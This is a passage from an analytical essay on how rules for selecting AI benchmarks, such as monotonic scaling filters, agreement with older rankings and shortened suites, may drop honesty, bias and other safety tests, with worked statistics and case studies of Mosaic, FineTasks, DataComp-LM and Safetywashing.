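Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs \$30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and makes commercial sense only if it is used for more than three years. Hardware companies therefore design chips for models that have already succeeded and have paying customers. Other kinds of model run slowly on those chips, so people may conclude that the ideas behind them are poor. Capsule networks, a design meant to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics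 chips and other AI accelerators. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which lack efficient hardware because companies have optimised their chips for Transformers, the design behind most language models.

Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a market for new designs.

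Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks might have disappointed anyway. Users also reasonably care about speed on existing chips. Hooker's argument is also incomplete as support for the neglect hypothesis, because it explains why certain methods win, not why evaluators choose certain criteria. The hardware lottery affects criteria only if people then assume that the winner's strengths are the ones worth measuring.

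### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks more directly affects what a test rewards. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used results from existing test suites to recalculate the rankings with different sets of tasks.

SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. When about 55 models were ranked on each set of four, six different models came first across the 70 sets, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

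These counts make the disagreement look larger than it may be. Many of the models were variants of the Transformer, and if two of them have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order. Dehghani and colleagues' other experiments avoid this problem to some extent by using Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of models into account:

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. If 80% of the pairs are in the same order, $\tau$ is 0.6.

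That was roughly the average correlation when Dehghani and colleagues compared the ranking of 32 models on each of the 19 image tasks in the VTAB suite with their overall ranking. On some tasks the correlation was negative, so models that did well overall tended to do badly on them. The averages were lower for programs that learn to control something from recorded data, at about 0.49 across 46 Atari games and 0.54 across nine simulated control tasks, though there were only seven programs to compare.

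Averaging scores across tasks favours a model with no serious weakness over one that is excellent at the single task a user needs. In the Long Range Arena, a suite of tasks for Transformers that handle long inputs, the overall winner among eleven models did not come first on any of the five individual tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. It fell to second place when they removed a task about following paths in an image, and to third when they instead removed a task about nested lists of operations.

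Some disagreement between tasks is expected, since a suite combines them because they measure different things. The experiments show that the choice of tasks greatly influences which model wins, but even a random choice could change the result, so this isn't evidence that selectors favour past winners.

Dehghani and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the research community, and like Koch, they point to reviewers who expect familiar benchmarks. They checked papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE. Seven of GLUE's tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text, which suits Transformers because they can relate the words of one text directly to those of the other. Dehghani and colleagues think that a different but equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged work on other designs, such as convolutional networks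 for language.

But GLUE's builders assembled it from existing datasets, and Dehghani and colleagues don't show that anyone picked those datasets because Transformers did well on them. A comparison over time would be better evidence. If the bias is real, suites the field adopted after a method's success should favour that method more than earlier suites did.

Individual researchers may also choose tasks that suit their own methods. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) suggests that researchers often decide how to design and analyse a comparison after seeing the results. Readers can't tell from a published study when the researchers made each choice.

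### Keeping the questions that current models fail

New models quickly saturate hard tests, as Wolfe points out in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, so test writers constantly need harder questions. One way to find them is to try candidate questions on current models and keep those the models get wrong. For example, ImageNet-A, a test for image classifiers, consists of photographs that a standard neural network misclassified.

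Keeping only the questions that current models fail makes a test depend on which models the writers used. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions and two models that each answer 60% correctly, but whose mistakes are unrelated. If the writers keep only the 400 questions that the first model fails, that model scores zero and the second scores about 60%. A later model can therefore beat the first without being better overall, because it makes different mistakes.

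The current leader is therefore at a disadvantage in the rankings, which is the opposite of what the neglect hypothesis might suggest. The effect on criteria could still fit the hypothesis. Writers can apply the rule easily only when each question has a clear right answer, which favours knowledge and problem-solving over qualities such as tactful honesty. They also discard questions that current models already handle well. If today's models reliably admit when a question has no answer, questions that test this will be dropped, and the new test will not show whether a later model has stopped doing it.

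That last step follows from the selection rule, not from a documented case. Developers can also avoid the problem with little effort by keeping the old questions and running them on each new model.

### Checking a new test against old rankings

The builders of a new benchmark have to persuade others that it measures something real. They most often do so by showing that it ranks models much as an established benchmark does. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. If the correlation is low, the builders may revise or abandon the new test. If everyone strictly required agreement, a test could succeed only by repeating what older tests had found. A sound calibration test could then fail, since calibration did not consistently follow accuracy in HELM.

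Many benchmark builders have used Chatbot Arena as their reference, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Collecting votes is slow, so developers have built automatic substitutes such as Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, and have promoted them for matching the Arena's ranking. Such a substitute inherits the voters' preferences, including any preference for a confident or attractive style.

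*LiveBench* (2024) compares its ranking with both of these tests. The general trends were similar, but some models were noticeably stronger on one test than another. LiveBench scores answers against known solutions, and the paper takes the differences as a sign of that method's advantage, because style can't affect the score. That may well be right. A preliminary experiment in the paper also suggested, though not definitively, that language models struggle to judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. But if a test's builders count agreement with other tests as support and disagreement as proof that theirs is better, the comparison can't count against their test unless they decide beforehand where the results should differ.

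How closely two benchmarks appear to agree also depends on how they are compared. Perlitz and colleagues found no standard procedure. In another version of their paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, they examined more than 40 benchmarks and found that overlooked choices of method could change the outcome significantly. One such choice, which models to include, can matter a great deal. Suppose two benchmarks rank the same ten models identically, except that the top four are in reverse order. Spearman's correlation across all ten is 0.88, which looks like strong agreement. Across the top four alone it is −1, so the 0.88 would not help someone choosing between the best models.

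Language models can now build benchmarks. *EvalBuilder* (2026) scores a generated benchmark partly by how well it reproduces a reference benchmark's ranking of models. One measure is how often the two benchmarks rank the same model higher in a pair. The paper reports results separately for models that were visible during construction and models held back until afterwards. This separation matters because a benchmark may reproduce the ranking only for the models used to build it.

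*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) shows how criteria can come to resemble the models that last succeeded. The goal was to find small sets of tasks that would rank agents in the same order as a full benchmark. One strategy, called greedy selection, chose the tasks that best reproduced the existing ranking. Its correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.99 on Terminal-Bench, the highest for any single benchmark. In the worst cases, when the agents being tested changed, the correlation fell to 0.56 on Online Mind2Web and 0.48 on SciCode. With a simpler strategy, picking tasks of medium difficulty, it stayed above 0.87 except on benchmarks with too few such tasks.

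The greedy strategy had been fitted to the ranking of one group of agents, and part of that ranking did not hold for others. This is the most direct evidence that matching past results can make a test worse. But it concerns reproducing a capability ranking, and doesn't show that builders have discarded safety tests for failing to match past results. That would be hard to establish, because tests that people abandon before publication usually leave no record. Some researchers also reject the strict rule. *BenchBrowser* (2026) treats disagreement between benchmarks as a clue to differences in what they measure and how they score answers.

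### Sutton's case for following what scales

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives the strongest defence of learning from past winners in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

Sutton argues that researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same. On that assumption, the best way to improve a program is to add what experts know. But computing gets cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. General methods such as search and learning can use the extra computation, and they overtake the handcrafted program. Many chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they were disappointed when a machine that relied on massive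 search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in ways of making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

If this is right, much of what looks like bias towards past winners is just learning from experience. Researchers who valued elegant rules in the 1980s, or theoretical guarantees in the 2000s, were often wrong about which methods would work best. Asking whether a method improves with scale would have corrected them. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* notes that scientists routinely choose theories partly for the results they expect from them, and that a theory's past success and recent rate of progress are reasonable grounds for those expectations.

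Events since 2019 have mostly strengthened Sutton's argument. Hooker pointed to falling returns from larger models, citing an image classifier that nearly doubled in size for a gain of about one percentage point in accuracy. But language models then improved greatly as developers used more computing power. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling has kept working but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's lesson to apply.

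Chess researchers, however, agreed that the better program was the one that won, so more computation could settle which method was better, though not which goals to have. Physicians wanted MYCIN to explain its advice so that they could judge it for themselves, not because they thought explanations would make it more accurate. Sutton's evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust researchers' taste in methods, but a much weaker reason to drop a property that users need. If general methods are the best way to achieve most goals, they may also be the best way to make models honest or well calibrated, provided someone measures those properties.

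### When agreement with past results is evidence

Agreement between an old test and a new one is good evidence when both are supposed to measure the same thing but use different sources. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares two tests of AI tools that review software. One tracks how developers behave in everyday work, and the other checks the tools against a fixed set of known problems. Across eleven tools, the two rankings by precision had a correlation of 0.69, and chance alone would produce agreement that strong only about 2% of the time. This result supports both tests, since either could have contradicted the other. The agreement was weaker when the score gave more weight to recall, the share of real problems that a tool finds. The researchers suggest using gaps between the two tests to decide which problems to add to or remove from the fixed set.

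A new test's agreement with an established one is circular evidence if builders chose the new test because the two agreed. If builders try many sets of questions and publish the one that best matches Chatbot Arena, the match shows only that they searched well, unless it also holds for new models. The evidence is also circular if people trust the established test because it agreed with earlier tests, since none of these tests may have been checked against an outcome outside the tests.

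Even real agreement can have an uninteresting cause. Suppose a new honesty test and an established one each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability. The two would then have a correlation of about 0.81 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. Statisticians remove the effect of a shared cause by calculating a partial correlation:

$$r_{12 \cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1g}r_{2g}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1g}^2)(1 - r_{2g}^2)}}$$

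Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two tests, and $r_{1g}$ and $r_{2g}$ are their correlations with general capability. If the honesty tests correlate at 0.81, the partial correlation is zero, and their agreement is no evidence that either measures honesty. If they correlate at 0.9, the partial correlation is about 0.47, so the tests share something beyond capability, though that might be question format rather than honesty.

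A low correlation with a capability ranking is no reason to reject an honesty test, because honest models need not be the most capable ones. A better check would be to compare the test's results with something outside the benchmarks, such as how often a model misleads people who rely on it in their work.

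## Are tests dropped when their scores do not rise with scale?

A few developers have published the rules they used to choose their tests. Several of these rules required a test's scores to rise as models received more training, which is the kind of rule the neglect hypothesis describes. These records are more direct evidence than citation counts because they include the rule and usually list some of the tests that failed it.

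### The Mosaic calibration

In 2024 Databricks, a data and AI company, re-examined its Mosaic Evaluation Gauntlet, a suite of 39 public benchmarks covering language understanding, reading comprehension, symbolic problem solving, world knowledge, commonsense and programming. The team wanted benchmarks that distinguished better models from worse ones, but it had no independent measure of model quality. It used the amount of training as a stand-in, because models generally improve with more parameters and data, and it trusted that pattern more than it trusted any single benchmark.

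The team trained five models with 3 billion parameters each on 20 to 500 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 60 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens per model. Databricks also reports the number of arithmetic operations, but those figures are about 20 times the usual estimate for models of this size, so the token ratios are more reliable.

A benchmark passed if its scores ranked the five models from least to most trained. A benchmark unrelated to training would do this by luck about once in 120 tries, so a pass is fairly good evidence of a real trend. A failure is weaker evidence that there is no trend, because one pair of models in the wrong order is enough to cause it, and noise can reverse a pair even when the trend is real.

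The team ran each benchmark with several different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. In a talk about the project, *Calibrating the Mosaic Evaluation Gauntlet*, Barton (2024) named HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two commonsense tests, among the benchmarks that scaled best. Others passed only with certain numbers of examples. Scores on StrategyQA, for example, rose with training when the prompt contained no examples and fell when it contained one. For benchmarks like this, the team chose a number of examples that worked, so each benchmark had several chances to pass.

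Databricks removed the benchmarks it called "poorly behaved", whose scores did not improve steadily and sometimes got worse. It kept MMLU and several maths tests because it wanted to improve at what they measured, even though the models did no better than guessing on them. Scores on these tests therefore could not show which model was best, and they added noise to the overall score.

That exception matters for the neglect hypothesis because Databricks was willing to set its rule aside when it cared enough about a test's subject, and its examples are all capabilities. A safety test could have qualified too, but only if somebody had argued for it.

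Barton called the idea behind the filter a "controversial assumption" and gave a practical reason for it. Databricks tries changes on small models before using them on large ones, so it needs tests that can detect when a change hurts a model's ability to scale. Some of the removed tests also appeared to be bad. Databricks suspected that some had one answer that was correct too often, repeated the same question with small variations, or had answers on which experts disagreed. Barton's example was a question from Social IQA, a test of social understanding, about how someone felt after drying a piece of paper, setting it on fire and blowing it away. Barton also suggested that some questions had leaked onto the internet alongside wrong answers from weaker models.

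Barton named two poorly behaved benchmarks, Social IQA and a maths test from the BIG-bench collection, and neither is a safety test. The Mosaic calibration therefore shows the selection rule in use, but doesn't show that the rule removed a safety property. Databricks acknowledged that it was possible that "any given benchmark measures capabilities that do not always improve with model scale", and that in such a case its decisions "would be misguided". Someone would have to read the questions to tell a broken test from a sound test of something that doesn't improve with scale.

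An earlier version of the Gauntlet included safety. The release notes for LLM Foundry, the software that contains the suite, announce "a new safety category" in version 0.1, according to a copy kept by Safety, a company that scans software packages for vulnerabilities. The six areas in the calibration post do not include that category. Neither document explains the change, and Databricks may have dropped the category before the experiment, so its absence is not evidence that the scaling rule removed it.

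### FineTasks and LilMoo

Other developers have used a numerical threshold instead of requiring a perfect order. In *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* (2024), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes building a suite of tests called FineTasks. The team wanted to choose training data in nine languages, including Thai, Swahili and Telugu, and needed tests that would work early in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text.

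The team gathered 185 tasks and trained 49 models to see how the scores behaved. Most of these were models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. It then checked each task in four ways:

- **Monotonicity.** The Spearman correlation between training step and score had to average at least 0.5 across the training runs.
- **Noise.** The team trained extra models that differed only in their random starting point and measured how much their scores varied. The mean score had to be more than 20 times this variation.
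- **Performance above chance.** At least some models had to do better than guessing.
- **Consistent ordering.** The ranking of models at one point in training had to resemble the ranking at the next, as measured by Kendall's correlation.

The team started with 185 tasks and kept 96, but not every task it cut had failed. It often had several versions of the same test and kept only one, preferably one written by native speakers. It allowed tasks in which a model writes its own answer to miss the noise target, and it kept one Telugu task as an exception so that the language would have a task of this kind. No reasoning task in Thai passed.

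One result is good evidence that monotonicity is a useful check on a test's quality. XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, worked in six of seven languages but failed in Chinese. The team tried four Chinese versions before it found one that passed, which was the only one written by native speakers and not machine-translated. Here a flat or erratic score was a sign of a badly made test, and the team fixed the problem by using a better version.

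Hugging Face justifies the rule by arguing that if a score doesn't improve during training, nobody can be sure it ever will. This makes sense for a skill that a model learns from text, but less sense for a propensity, such as the tendency to accept a user's mistaken assumption, because training on more text may not make the tendency stronger or weaker.

*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes LilMoo, a Hindi model with 0.6 billion parameters. The team used similar checks to choose tests for it. They ran ten tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. For each test they measured how much the score jumped between checkpoints, how large it was relative to its variation, and how closely it tracked training progress. They kept six tests and dropped four, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats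 popular falsehoods. The other three covered cause and effect, sentence inference and the sentiment of film reviews.

Fatimah and colleagues' filter removed TruthfulQA, an honesty test whose scores fluctuated and never rose five percentage points above the 22.5% expected from guessing. They kept MMLU, although it never rose five points above its own guessing level either, and they list both tests among those with erratic curves. They say that the six tests they kept had high correlations with training and good signal-to-noise ratios, so those measures may have separated MMLU from TruthfulQA. The two tests look much alike on the other evidence in the paper.

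The loss may also be smaller than it seems, because researchers dispute whether TruthfulQA measures anything separate from general capability. Fatimah and colleagues did pay some attention to safety by training a classifier to score their Hindi text for toxicity, but none of the ten tests checked whether the finished model wrote toxic text.

### The 22 core tasks of DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (2024) was also a project for choosing training data, in which researchers compare datasets by training similar models on each. It reports an EXTENDED score based on 53 tasks and a CORE score based on 22 of them, chosen because they gave a low-variance signal of learning, even in small models.

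The calculation of CORE first adjusts each task for guessing. If $a_t$ is the model's accuracy on task $t$ and $b_t$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, then

$$\text{CORE} = \frac{1}{22}\sum_{t=1}^{22}\frac{a_t - b_t}{1 - b_t}$$

A model that gets 40% on a four-choice test scores $(0.40 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2$ on that task.

CORE omits all the bias and privacy tests in the longer list. These are BBQ, two Winogender sets that test for gender bias, and a test of whether a model can recognise personal information in business text. CORE also omits a test of whether a model can tell popular misconceptions from the truth.

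CORE also leaves out MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, so the filter did not exclude only safety tests. Models with 1 billion parameters scored about 25% on MMLU under the project's main scoring method, which is what guessing would give.

Small test size explains only part of the omission. The Winogender sets have 60 examples each, so their scores are bound to be noisy, but BBQ has 55,006 examples and the privacy test has 3,395. CORE also includes a task with only 32 examples. BBQ may have stayed near chance in small models, or its scores may not have risen with training. *DataComp-LM* gives a reason only for the set as a whole, so it isn't clear which applied to BBQ.

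MMLU kept some influence despite its exclusion. Several of the project's results tables give it its own column next to CORE, so anyone comparing datasets would see it. The bias and privacy tests count only as individual tasks within the EXTENDED average, where a change in any one is hard to notice. As in the Mosaic calibration, a popular capability test that didn't suit small models received special treatment.

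Researchers were still using CORE in 2026. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) uses it to track how models improve with computing power, though only on 18 of its 22 tasks because of an evaluation error. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses it as a primary measure, and *MoME* (2026) uses the copy included with nanochat, a software package for training small language models. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) groups the 22 tasks into language understanding, world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, symbolic problem solving and reading comprehension.

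The researchers in these papers adopted a convenient and familiar suite, and with it a choice that another team had made in 2024 for models of up to 7 billion parameters. They may have had no view about bias tests. A selection rule can therefore affect many projects whose members never applied it.

### Spread instead of a rising trend

Developers can look for reliable tests without requiring scores to rise. At the Allen Institute for AI, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied what makes a benchmark useful for decisions based on small models. They define signal as the largest gap between any two models, divided by the average score:

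$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

Here $m_j$ and $m_k$ are the final scores of two models trained with similar amounts of computation, and $\bar{m}$ is the mean across all the models. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores $c_i$ over its last $n$ checkpoints, divided by their mean $\bar{c}$:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar{c}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

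The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. If a group of models scores between 30% and 42%, with a mean of 36%, the signal is 12/36, or 0.33. If one model's last few checkpoints also average 36%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the noise is 0.9/36, or 0.025, and the ratio is about 13.

To test whether this ratio was useful, Heineman and colleagues used DataDecide, a suite of models that the institute had already trained on 25 datasets. They compared small models of 60 million to 750 million parameters with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same datasets. For each benchmark they calculated decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that ranked in the same order at both sizes. The correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy was $R = 0.791$, so the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Neither signal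 nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

These formulas don't require scores to rise with scale. The signal uses an absolute value, so it doesn't depend on which model scored higher, and the models being compared have had similar amounts of training. An honesty test would do well if different datasets produced clearly different levels of honesty, even if longer training made no difference. A developer can therefore require reliability without requiring monotonicity.

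But the 30 tasks in the study cover only knowledge, maths and code, so Heineman and colleagues did not test whether their ratio works for safety properties. They took most of the tasks from existing evaluation suites for language model development, and even a neutral rule cannot select a kind of test that was not among the candidates.

Which tests are most useful also depends on model size. Ai2's summary, *Signal and Noise* (2025), reports that ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, is among the most useful for small models, while HumanEval, a coding test, and MATH 500 are more useful for large ones. A test that fails at one size may therefore be worth trying again at a larger one.

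### How the rules treat the same test

A made-up example shows how these rules differ. Suppose a developer runs two tests on each of five checkpoints, ordered by increasing computation. One is a knowledge test. The other consists of questions based on a false premise, and the model gets credit for pointing out the mistake. Both tests have noise of one percentage point.

| | Knowledge test | False-premise test |
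|---|---|---|
| Scores, from least to most computation | 40, 52, 61, 70, 78 | 55, 62, 48, 60, 51 |
| Spearman correlation with computation | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Mean score divided by noise | 60 | 55 |
| Largest gap divided by noise | 38 | 14 |
| Ranks all five in order? | Yes | No |
| Spearman of at least 0.5? | Yes | No |
| Mean over noise above 20? | Yes | Yes |

The false-premise scores rank 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, with 1 the lowest. Subtracting these ranks from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and squaring the differences gives 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26. The correlation is therefore $1 - 156/120 = -0.3$. The false-premise test comfortably passes Hugging Face's noise rule but fails its monotonicity rule and would also fail the Databricks rule.

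The test still detects a difference between checkpoints. Its score falls by 14 points from the second to the third. With noise of one point in each score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the fall is about ten times what chance would typically produce. A developer who had dropped the test would not find out that the third checkpoint accepts more false premises than the second.

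This conclusion depends on how the developer measured the noise. Scoring the same checkpoint repeatedly captures only the randomness in its answers. If training the model again from a different random start would move the score by ten points, the fall from 62 to 48 could be due to chance in one training run. Hugging Face's noise measure includes variation between training runs.

Five checkpoints are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the scores were unrelated to computation, about 22% of the possible orderings would still give a correlation of 0.5 or more. A developer with so little data would keep some irrelevant tests and reject some good ones.

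The middle two measures in the table are easy to confuse because Hugging Face and the Allen Institute both call theirs a "signal-to-noise ratio". Hugging Face divides the mean score by the noise, so a test on which every model scores exactly 55 would pass easily even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute divide the gap between models by the noise, so a test gets a higher ratio when it separates the models more.

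### Weights in a combined index

A test can also stay in a collection and have little effect on the final number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used general capability score, is a good example. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

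$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

This is the exam model described earlier, with the AI model's capability $C_m$ as the ability, $D_b$ as the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ as the slope. The calculation estimates all three together from the published scores.

A benchmark with a shallow slope $\alpha_b$ gives little information about capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50% and rises by $\alpha_b/4$ per unit of capability. Noise of $s$ in the score therefore produces an uncertainty of $4s/\alpha_b$ in the estimated capability. If the noise is five percentage points, a benchmark with a slope of 1.5 determines capability to within about 0.13 units, but one with a slope of 0.2 only to within 1 unit.

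Statistical information is the inverse square of this uncertainty, so at the midpoint the shallow benchmark provides $(0.2/1.5)^2$, or about 1/56, as much information as the steep one. If their noise were the same, about 56 shallow benchmarks would have as much influence as one steep benchmark. In practice the noise differs between benchmarks, and the index estimates it separately for each.

The slopes of Epoch's own examples differ less. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has one of 0.21. The two have the same difficulty, and if their noise were also equal, WeirdML would give about a seventh as much information as ARC-AGI at the midpoint.

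The index also assumes that every slope is positive. If more capable models did steadily worse on a false-premise test, the best available fit would be a nearly flat slope with a lot of noise. If negative slopes were allowed, a steady decline would be as informative about capability as a steady rise, because the information depends on the square of the slope.

None of this is a mistake in an index of general capability, just as a thermometer shouldn't respond to humidity. *a benchmark is a sensor* makes a similar comparison and points out that a benchmark can be more sensitive to some capabilities than to others. A benchmark with a shallow slope in the index responds weakly to general capability but may respond strongly to something else. Problems arise when people use the index to judge which model is better overall.

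Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote that a single number obviously can't capture everything a model can do. They also compared models' scores with the formula's predictions. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. If the index included an honesty test, the same comparison could reveal a model that was unusually honest for its level of capability.

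The original list of benchmarks had no test of honesty, calibration or refusal. The closest to a safety test was Cybench, which measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the index counts a higher score on it as more capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the group looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The weights have not reduced the influence of honesty, calibration or refusal, because these were already left out when the benchmarks were chosen. That choice is reasonable given the purpose of the index.

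### Shortening a suite

Full evaluations are expensive, so developers often look for a smaller set of questions or tasks that ranks models in the same way. This can remove the test for a property even if no rule excludes tests whose scores don't rise with scale. Suppose a suite averages 22 tasks, one of which tests honesty. A gap of 22 points between two models on the honesty test changes the gap between their averages by only one point. A program that searches for the smallest set of tasks with the same overall ranking can therefore usually leave out the honesty test with little effect on the ranking, particularly if the other 21 tasks rank models in similar ways.

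That follows from how averages work and is not a documented case. Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 had a higher combined ratio than the full test. Using only those 16 also reduced the error in predicting a large model's score by 32%, according to Ai2. This helps anyone who wants a reliable overall score, but the procedure would drop even an important subject if its scores were noisy.

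Developers may not need to fit the shorter set to old rankings. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) compared four methods of choosing a small set of questions with random selection. Some of the methods pick questions to represent larger groups of questions on which earlier models behaved alike. For each method, they measured how far apart two models' scores on the full test had to be for the short version to rank the models correctly at least 80% of the time.

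With only ten questions, no method of selecting them could consistently rank models 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, though the best method beat random selection. Developers usually want to compare models with closer scores, which often took as many as 250 questions. At that size, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods. With 25 questions, 51% of the comparisons between 8-billion-parameter chat models were unreliable.

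These results concern capability tests, but they suggest random selection as a safeguard, because it gives every question the same chance of staying, whatever its relationship to past rankings. A developer who can run a few hundred questions can sample questions for each property separately and lose little precision compared with a method fitted to earlier models.

### The case for early training

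Much of this filtering has a good innocent explanation. Mosaic, FineTasks, LilMoo and CORE all guide decisions during pretraining, often with small models, when many safety properties don't yet exist in a meaningful form. A model that has only learned to predict text may not recognise a question as a request, so a developer learns very little by testing whether it refuses harmful requests. Developers usually teach refusal and helpful behaviour in post-training, the later stage that turns such a model into an assistant. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* lists safety, along with maths, code and factuality, among the skills that developers began improving in post-training around 2023.

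Hugging Face leaves out hard tasks such as maths for a similar reason. It calls them useful but unsuitable for early evaluation, because models stay at chance level for a long time. A developer could leave safety tests out of a pretraining suite for the same reason and still run dozens of them before release, so leaving them out is weak evidence that a company neglects safety overall.

The explanation works better for refusal, sycophancy and acceptance of human oversight than for bias and privacy. BBQ and the personal information test are multiple-choice or yes-or-no tasks that need no assistant training, and *DataComp-LM* ran them on pretrained models as part of EXTENDED. The choice of training text can also affect how biased a model becomes. A dataset that produced slightly better reading comprehension but much stronger stereotypes than another would score higher on CORE.

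Early training does not explain the exceptions either. LilMoo never rose five points above chance on MMLU, TruthfulQA or MILU, an Indian knowledge test, so Fatimah and colleagues concluded that all three were probably better suited to larger models or later stages of training. They kept the two knowledge tests, MMLU and MILU, in the suite but dropped TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness.

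## Do safety tests measure anything other than general capability?

A developer who drops a safety test such as TruthfulQA loses little information if capability tests already rank models in the same order. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran safety and capability tests on the same models and compared the rankings. Scores on around half of the safety tests closely followed general capability. Scores on others were only weakly related to it, and more capable models did worse on a few.

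### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues began with 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and a test of medical knowledge. They ran these on 26 chat models, trained to act as assistants, and 27 base models, trained only to predict text. They analysed the two groups separately and based their main results on the chat models.

They arranged the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Then they standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count more than others.

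The next step was principal component analysis, a method of summarising many columns of numbers in a few. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, the model's capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

The weights $w_j$ form the first principal component, meaning that they give $c$ the largest variance across the models of any weights whose squares add up to 1. With only two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights would be 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. The chat models' actual scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

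This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results, about what one would expect from the correlations between the benchmarks. If every pair of $b$ benchmarks had the same correlation $r$, the share would be $(1 + (b-1)r)/b$. The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.675, which gives 70% for 12 benchmarks. The score fits some benchmarks better than others, and its correlation with MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, was only 0.615.

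Ren and colleagues adjusted each safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they noted that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.815. They also compared the safety scores with estimates of the computing power used to train each model. The safety scores that correlated strongly with capability also correlated strongly with computing power.

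### Which safety tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so their 82.2% for ETHICS is a correlation of 0.822. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.822 |
| ANLI | The model correctly judges sentence pairs that fooled older models | 0.815 |
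| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | The model avoids popular misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Another language model rates its conversation highly | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions vary little with a person's age, gender or race | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It does not favour stereotyped sentences | 0.285 |
| RMS calibration error on MMLU | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.201 (with MMLU accuracy) |
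| Jailbreaks, three kinds | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.284 to −0.428 |
| Sycophancy | It does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, three subjects | It lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.811 to −0.875 |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the relationship between safety and capability may have changed.

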